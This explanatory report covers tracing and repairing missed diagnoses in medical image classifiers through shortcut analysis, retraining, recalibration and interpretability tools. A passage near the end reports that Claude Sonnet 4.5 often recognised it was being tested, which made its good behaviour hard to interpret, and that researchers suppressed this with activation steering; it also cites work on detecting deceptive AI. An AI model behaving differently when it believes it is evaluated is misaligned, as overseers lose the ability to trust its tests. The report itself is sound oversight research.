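For pneumothorax, the balanced set would contain equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, and half of each group would have a drain. The drain would then not predict the label, so the new layer should give it little weight. The method works less well if the shortcut always predicted the label in training and the real feature is much harder to learn, because the network may never have learned the real feature.

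Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried this on images of skin lesions. In their training data, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did. For testing, they digitally added patches to images of malignant lesions. The table shows the share of each group that the network classified correctly.

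| Test images | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Among lesions without a patch, retraining removed about 103 misses and added about 275 false alarms. A lower threshold might have done just as well. If the scores of benign and malignant lesions followed bell curves of equal width, lowering the original threshold until specificity fell to 77.7% would have raised sensitivity to about 88%. Le and colleagues did not test a lower threshold, so it is unclear whether retraining helped this group more than a lower threshold would have.

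Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, which switched off many neurons that responded mainly to patches. The repair was still incomplete because some of the remaining neurons responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. Retraining the last layer can change the weight of such a neuron but can't separate its two responses.

A 2026 study suggests that even retraining the last layer may be unnecessary. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that if most training patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, a network learns to start from a higher score whenever it sees a drain. To undo this, one can shift each group's logits to a common starting point:

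new logit = old logit + ln[π*/(1 − π*)] − ln[π_g/(1 − π_g)]

π_g is the share of training patients in group g who have the disease, and π* is the share chosen for both groups. Suppose π_g is 75% for patients with a drain and 25% for those without, and π* is 50%. The correction then subtracts 1.1 from every logit in the first group and adds 1.1 to every logit in the second. The invented missed pneumothorax had no drain, so its logit would rise from −0.3 to +0.8. Correcting the logits this way is the same as using a different threshold for each group. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted each group's correction to validation cases, using a method that can stretch the scale as well as shift it.

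The network was trained on X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and tested on two sets of patients. In the first, only patients with a pneumothorax had drains, so relying on drains as a shortcut helped. In the second, only patients without one had drains, so the shortcut led to errors. The table gives AUROC.

| Version of the network | Shortcut helps | Shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.226 |
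| Last layer retrained | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| Scores recalibrated for each group | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Recalibration adjusts only the final score, so the ordinary network's score must already have contained useful information about the disease, hidden by the effect of the drain. A practical drawback is that the hospital must know whether each patient has a drain. The test used only 100 X-rays and did not count misses at a fixed threshold.

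### Suppressing a shortcut

If a trace leads to a shortcut, the repair can target it directly. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, combine the search and the repair in a cycle:

1. Cluster the network's attributions, or look at the images that matter most to each channel, to find suspicious cues. A person decides which cues are shortcuts.
2. Train a concept vector for the cue, then use it to mark where the cue appears in each image.
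3. Correct the network.
4. Test it on the original images and on copies with the cue pasted in, then repeat the cycle for the next cue.

They compared several corrections for the third step. One, called Right for the Right Reasons, adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = ‖∇ₓL ∘ M‖²

L is the ordinary loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to each pixel, and M is a mask that is 1 on the cue and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is large when small changes to the cue would alter the loss. Another correction shifts a layer's activations along the concept vector. This can be done each time the network is used, to reduce the cue's signal to the level typical of images without the cue, or during fine-tuning, to teach later layers to ignore it.

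In one experiment, Pahde and colleagues added text to the training images of one class of skin lesion. The table shows accuracy with the text added to every test image and on the original images, for the correction that worked best on each network.

| Network | Text added, before | Text added, after | Original images, before | Original images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 19.1% | 32.4% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
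| ResNet-18 | 35.6% | 75.7% | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 30.2% | 79.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% |

The researchers fine-tuned only the last layers, which they think was too little for VGG-16. In EfficientNet-B0, the text did far less harm after fine-tuning, but its share of the heatmap rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%, so anyone judging the repair by the heatmap would have thought it had failed.

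Real plasters, which usually appear beside benign lesions, are closer to an ordinary cause of missed melanomas. With real plasters, the penalty raised VGG-16's accuracy only slightly on images with a pasted plaster, from 71.5% to 74.4%, and lowered its accuracy on the original images from 80.1% to 78.0%. The study reports overall accuracy and F1, but not how many missed melanomas the penalty recovered.

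Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended the cycle to endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart recordings, and made it easier to label examples of a cue. They warn that suppressing a cue can cause "collateral damage" by also suppressing a valid feature with a similar direction. On endoscopy images without the planted timestamp, accuracy was 83% when they suppressed the timestamp's direction in every image, but 97% when they suppressed it only in images where the network seemed to detect the timestamp.

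Suppressing a single direction may not be enough. In the drain experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains vary in side, position and angle. The paper also reports that if the whole network keeps training, the shortcut can shift to a new direction that the penalty doesn't cover. To counter this with bird photographs, the researchers recalculated the direction every 50 training steps, which raised accuracy in the worst group from about 85% to 95%.

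### Adjusting single neurons

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) describes neuron-level repair as first locating the neurons responsible for failures, then searching for better weights. For example, I-REPAIR uses gradients to find weights that affect failures more than correct results. CARE searches with particle swarm optimization, which repeatedly adjusts many candidate sets of weights, drawing each towards the best found so far.

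The search has to balance corrected errors against new ones. In the invented pneumothorax classifier, raising the pleural-line weight from 3 to 3.6 corrects the miss. But in a healthy scan with a lung-texture average of 0.7, where a skin fold gives a pleural-line average of 0.65, the same change raises the logit from −0.25 to +0.14 and causes a false alarm. The baseline, lowering the threshold just enough to catch the miss, would also have flagged this scan, so the new weight is no better here.

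The evidence for these methods comes mostly from outside medicine. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) tested a repair tool on photographs of cars, and the researchers had to search by hand for settings that fixed errors without creating others. *PRUNE* (2025) defines a successful repair partly by whether the network gives the right answer on the known failures. A medical classifier could meet that condition by memorising the missed scans used in the repair, so the repair needs to be tested on other misses.

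### What a successful repair proves

A repair can reduce misses even if the trace was wrong. Retraining brings in new data, changes the class balance and may shift every score, and any of these can help. The control is to repeat the repair on a random component, with the same data and amount of training. The result supports the trace only if the targeted repair reduces misses more than the control does at the same specificity.

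Predicting which misses a repair will correct also helps test the trace. Suppose an investigator traces 40 misses to the absence of a drain and another 40 to faint pleural lines. A repair aimed at the drain shortcut should correct many of the first group and few of the second. If it corrects the same share of both, it probably works for some other reason.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* attributed 61 of 145 classification errors on photographs to the layers that extract features and the other 84 to the final layers. If these attributions are right, retraining the last layer should mainly correct errors among the 84.

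*DDxBasis* (2026) tests a trace without retraining. It divides the evidence for each diagnosis among a few axes. For each image, the researchers took the axis that counted most against the correct class and replaced its value with that class's average. On skin images, this raised balanced accuracy from 82.3% to 94.8%, while correcting the worst single concept raised it only to 85.1%. The errors were therefore concentrated in a few axes. But the researchers used the correct answer to choose each change, so a hospital couldn't use this method as a repair. Choosing changes this way also makes an improvement very likely.

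A trace can be correct even when the repair based on it fails. The planted text did cause VGG-16's errors, but most of the corrections barely helped.

### Looking for new errors

A repaired classifier can miss fewer cancers overall but still miss some that the original caught. If misses fall from 9 to 6, the repair may have corrected 3 and created none, or corrected 5 and created 2. Developers should run both versions on the same scans and count corrected and new misses separately.

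The imaginary programme of 10,000 people is too small to show that a repair works. If a repair had no real effect, each cancer whose result changed would be equally likely to be a corrected miss or a new one. Three changes would then all go the same way a quarter of the time. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least 6 corrected misses, even with no new ones. A test set with several hundred confirmed cancers and enough healthy scans to measure false alarms would be more informative.

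The developers should then repeat the comparison at other hospitals, since a shortcut or threshold can behave differently there. However, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same shortcut can exist at both the old and new hospitals, so a classifier may pass a test at the new one while still relying on it. The test set should therefore include cases where the disease appears without the shortcut, or the shortcut without the disease, such as untreated pneumothoraces and healthy lungs with a chest drain.

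The same comparison is needed for each patient group, with misses and false alarms counted separately. Scanner or software updates can change a classifier's performance even after a successful repair. Hall quotes an editorial on the *Radiology* study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of scans that represents its own patients.

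## Are today's interpretability tools strong enough for this?

Suppose a hospital's classifier misses a cancer, and an interpretability tool attributes the miss to a weak response in one group of channels. The developer might retrain the classifier in response, and the hospital might change which patients it uses the classifier for. Both need to know how far to trust the tool, but no tool for medical images appears to provide all the evidence they would want.

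### What a strong tool would have to deliver

If a tool correctly identifies the cause of a missed tumour, changing that cause should correct the miss, and changes of the same size elsewhere should not. Otherwise the developer may repair something harmless while the classifier keeps missing similar tumours. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe common problems with causes found inside networks. Changing a feature can alter several behaviours at once, or have the intended effect on one input but not on a similar one. Several features can also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

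The tool should also estimate how much its account leaves out. The 0.54% of variance that the autoencoder in *PSF-Med* left unexplained sounds negligible, but variance is a squared measure. The missing part is still about 7% of the activations' typical distance from their average, since √0.0054 ≈ 0.073. For a diagnosis, it is more useful to measure the missing part in logits. If h is the last layer's activations, ĥ the autoencoder's reconstruction and w the final weights, then

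logit left out = w · (h − ĥ)

If a scan's logit fell 0.3 short of the threshold and the part of the activation missing from the autoencoder's reconstruction contributed −0.5, that part is enough to account for the whole miss. For an earlier layer, the investigator can replace the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, run the rest of the network and record how much the logit changes.

A hospital needs to know how often a tool identifies the wrong cause, because a convincing wrong answer can end an investigation too early. Suppose tests with planted causes show that a tool attributes 80% of the misses caused by a shortcut, and 20% of the others, to a shortcut. If shortcuts caused 10 of a hospital's 100 misses, the tool would attribute 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90 to a shortcut. Only 8 of these 26 attributions, or 31%, would be correct. Showing that a tool rarely errs also takes many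 tests. A tool that makes no mistakes in 30 tests could still have an error rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

Ma and colleagues measure errors in recognising a bad tumour outline, not in explaining why it is bad. Their result also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Doubling the number of latents lowered F1 from 63.5 to 57.4, below the score of the simpler method, which compares altered copies of the image.

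Developers can already test for chest drains and text markers, so an interpretability tool is most useful when it finds a cause nobody suspected. Heatmaps did poorly at this in the planted-cause experiments. *Graph-Aware and Sequence-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Cancer Detection* suggests examining whether a missed lesion was subtle, poorly represented or missed by one part of the model, but a fixed list can't reveal other causes.

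Finally, the explanation should hold at other hospitals, because companies sell the same product to many of them. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to all of them could represent "doctor" or "male", and the data can't be used to tell which. Similarly, if every patient with a pneumothorax at one hospital has a drain, a channel that responds to all of them could represent the pneumothorax or the drain. Lee and colleagues also cite a real case from a language model, in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

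### The case that the tools will mature

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects internal analysis to become a reliable way to diagnose a wide range of faults in a model, and compares the goal to an MRI scan. He bet that the field would get there within 5 to 10 years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

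His argument rests largely on the speed of recent progress. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its language models, Claude 3 Sonnet. In a separate exercise, one team deliberately introduced a fault into a model and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The task resembles explaining a false negative, although the exercise doesn't show how well the tools would have worked alone.

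Amodei acknowledges that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million found so far are at most 3% of them. He also sees a gap between finding concepts and doing anything useful with them. Medical image classifiers are usually far smaller than Claude, which may make the search easier, but it could still miss a feature for a rare lesion.

Some radiologists share his optimism. In *Beyond Explainability*, Khosravi proposes replacing heatmaps with sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the next, leading to the output. In one example, Anthropic researchers gave a language model the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and had it choose one more symptom to ask about. Features for pregnancy, blood pressure and liver problems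 fed into a feature for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia feature, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder.

This is good evidence that the feature affected the answer, but the model was given text rather than a scan, and its diagnosis was already sensible. To trace a miss, an investigator would need one graph for the missed scan and another for a copy in which the model detected the abnormality, because an inactive feature would not appear in the graph of the missed scan.

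Khosravi argues that radiology suits this research because radiologists can check a feature called "pneumothorax" against their own annotations. That would test whether the name is accurate, but testing the feature's effect still requires an intervention. *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems* adds that these methods need a lot of computation, transfer poorly between network designs and are hard to explain to clinicians.

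### What the field itself finds lacking

In a 2025 survey, Sharkey and colleagues, some of them from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe several gaps in current tools. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, so graphs built from them contain "error nodes" for whatever the autoencoders missed. If the evidence for a tumour passes through an error node, the graph can't be used to trace it further. They also warn that researchers often treat hypotheses as conclusions, and that the tools have not consistently beaten simpler methods.

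Neel Nanda, one of the survey's contributors, has since become more pessimistic about complete explanations. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for near-complete understanding and instead tests its methods on practical tasks. He still considers sparse autoencoders useful, mainly for suggesting unexpected explanations.

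One of his examples comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test. A similar baseline for a missed lesion would be to add the average difference in activations between detected and missed lesions. A more elaborate explanation should outperform this baseline before anyone relies on it.

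Stephen Casper, another contributor to the survey, had already argued for an engineering standard in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, which asks why so much research has produced so few tools that help with real problems. By this standard, a tool for tracing misses should find faults in classifiers that hospitals use and lead to repairs that work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team's statement of its new approach, similarly calls for measuring progress with empirical tests.

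*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a field pursuing such measures will stop trying to understand its models. This risk applies to misses, because a team rewarded only for how many it corrects could lower the classifier's threshold without learning what caused them. Requiring the team to also predict which misses a repair will correct makes this shortcut harder.

Amodei's hope has critics in AI safety too. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that interpretability does not offer a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. But explaining a missed tumour is a more modest goal than certifying that an advanced AI is honest. The investigator knows the correct answer and can edit the scan to see how the classifier's output changes.

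### False reassurance about individual patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explainability methods are unlikely to help clinicians decide about individual patients. A clinician who sees a heatmap often can't tell whether the classifier used the highlighted region sensibly, and has to rely on intuition. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue against requiring such explanations by law. The black box still makes the decision, so an explanation added afterwards can leave people with what they call "ersatz understanding" (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*).

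*To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. A radiologist might dismiss a faint lesion more readily if the software gives a plausible reason for calling the scan normal.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer seven criticisms of this kind. They reply that every technology can fail, and that people can learn when to distrust it. They add that many researchers misuse p-values, but that this isn't a good reason to abandon significance testing. They concede that the criticism of explanations for individual patients applies mostly to images. An explanation based on a patient's glucose level means something to a doctor, but a bright area over a kidney doesn't show whether the classifier recognised the kidney or something else there.

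Ghassemi thinks explanations should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of her talks. Tracing a known miss falls between this kind of audit and an explanation at the bedside. It concerns one patient, but the investigator already has the right diagnosis and enough time to test the proposed cause. Her criticism therefore applies fully to a heatmap that someone accepts without testing, but much less to a cause that has passed an intervention test.

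### Models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start. She reasons that a simple explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly accurate one would be as complicated as the black box itself. According to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, explanations added after a model is built still dominate clinical AI.

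One alternative is a concept bottleneck model, which scores a scan for expert-chosen concepts and bases its diagnosis only on those scores. *From black-box prediction to transparent insight* proposes such models for liver cancer, using concepts from the standard reporting system LI-RADS. One of these concepts is washout, in which a lesion loses contrast dye faster than the surrounding liver.

The invented pneumothorax classifier works in much the same way if we treat its three channels as named concepts. In the missed case, a radiologist could see that the pleural-line score was only 0.6 and raise it to 0.9. That would raise the logit from −0.3 to +0.6, and the classifier would report the pneumothorax. Lee and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Koh and colleagues in which such corrections by experts significantly improved a model for assessing knee arthritis on X-rays.

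The design shows which score led to the miss, but not why the pleural-line score was low, because an ordinary neural network still computes that score from the pixels. If most training patients with a pleural line also had a drain, the network could learn to raise the pleural-line score in images that show a drain. The diagnosis would then depend partly on the drain, even though the score is labelled as a pleural line. The design also wouldn't reveal a cause outside the chosen concepts. Lee and colleagues note that concepts chosen for one task or dataset often don't transfer to another.

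Concepts that refer to something measurable are easier to check. Wang and colleagues list a link to physical properties, such as size or tissue density, as one of their five elements of interpretability in medical imaging. If a model estimates that a nodule is 4 mm wide and a radiologist measures 9 mm, the error is clear, whereas a score for "irregular shape" is harder to dispute.

*The Allure of Simplicity* cites a different design, a 2021 model for breast masses that Rudin developed with Barnett and colleagues. It explains its predictions by comparing each mass with earlier cases. If such a model missed a cancer, the comparisons could show that the mass resembled none of its malignant examples, which would suggest adding similar cases to the training data.

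Interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes on some tasks, but the evidence is weaker for images than for tables of measurements. Cinà and colleagues cite an interpretable model that predicts strokes as well as the most accurate algorithms, and a simple, accurate model that predicts reoffending. Both use named variables as inputs. The knee result is from 2020 and depended on experts correcting the model while they used it. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same recent scans and count their misses at the same specificity.

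A somewhat less accurate model could still be the better choice if clinicians catch more of its errors. In a hypothetical set of 60 cancers, a black box misses 9 and clinicians catch 2 of those, so 7 remain missed. An interpretable model misses 12, but clinicians catch 6 of those, so 6 remain missed. Only a trial with clinicians could show whether interpretable models have this advantage.

### Validation and monitoring without an explanation

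Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Some researchers argue that the same standard should apply to AI, which would make explanations secondary. A trial can show which of two classifiers misses fewer cancers, and most hospitals need to know that before they need an explanation of any one miss.

Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials, but they argue against treating the two as alternatives. They point out that hospitals allow only specialists to operate X-ray machines because some failures require an understanding of how the machines work. They add that trials are slow and expensive, and that explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before testing it on patients.

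Monitoring a classifier in use is also slow to reveal extra misses, because few patients with a negative result have a biopsy. If sensitivity in the imaginary screening programme fell from 85% to 75%, the expected number of misses would rise from 9 to 15. But 15 or more misses would occur by chance about 3% of the time even if sensitivity were still 85%, and the missed cancers may not be discovered for months or years.

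Hospitals also can't assume that a doctor's review will catch the errors in the meantime. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a June 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), that time pressure and automation bias often reduce human oversight to cursory approval. The mammography readers whose sensitivity fell when the software missed a cancer are a clear example.

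### Access to the classifier

Even a perfect method for tracing false negatives to a model's components would be of little use to most hospitals on their own, because commercial products usually don't give customers the weights or activations. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* distinguishes between opacity caused by a system's complexity and opacity that companies impose to protect trade secrets. If a company keeps a model's workings secret, a hospital can't inspect them even if the model is interpretable.

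| Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, edited images, SHAP from sampled images | The output score for each altered scan |
| Gradient heatmaps, integrated gradients | The weights, or software that returns gradients |
| Probes, sparse autoencoders | Activations from many scans |
| Ablation, activation patching | A way to change activations while the network runs |
| Retraining a layer | The weights and labelled scans |

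A hospital can therefore test causes in the image, preferably on a system separate from patients' records, if the product accepts edited scans. If the product returns only "positive" or "negative", occlusion loses most of its detail, but the hospital can still measure how much more contrast a lesion would have needed to be detected. It doubles the lesion's contrast, checks that the result becomes positive, and then repeatedly halves the range in which the change occurs. If the original contrast is 1, seven more runs locate the change to within 0.01.

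Training a substitute classifier and examining that instead is riskier. Two separately trained copies of the same network can produce quite different heatmaps, so a cause found in the substitute may not have contributed to the product's error.

A better arrangement is for the company to trace the miss internally and give the hospital a prediction it can test. For example, if the company attributes the miss to a text marker in the corner, it should predict which of the hospital's other missed scans the product will classify as positive once the marker is erased. The hospital can then edit those scans and a comparison set, run the product on them and count how many it classifies as positive, without seeing the weights.
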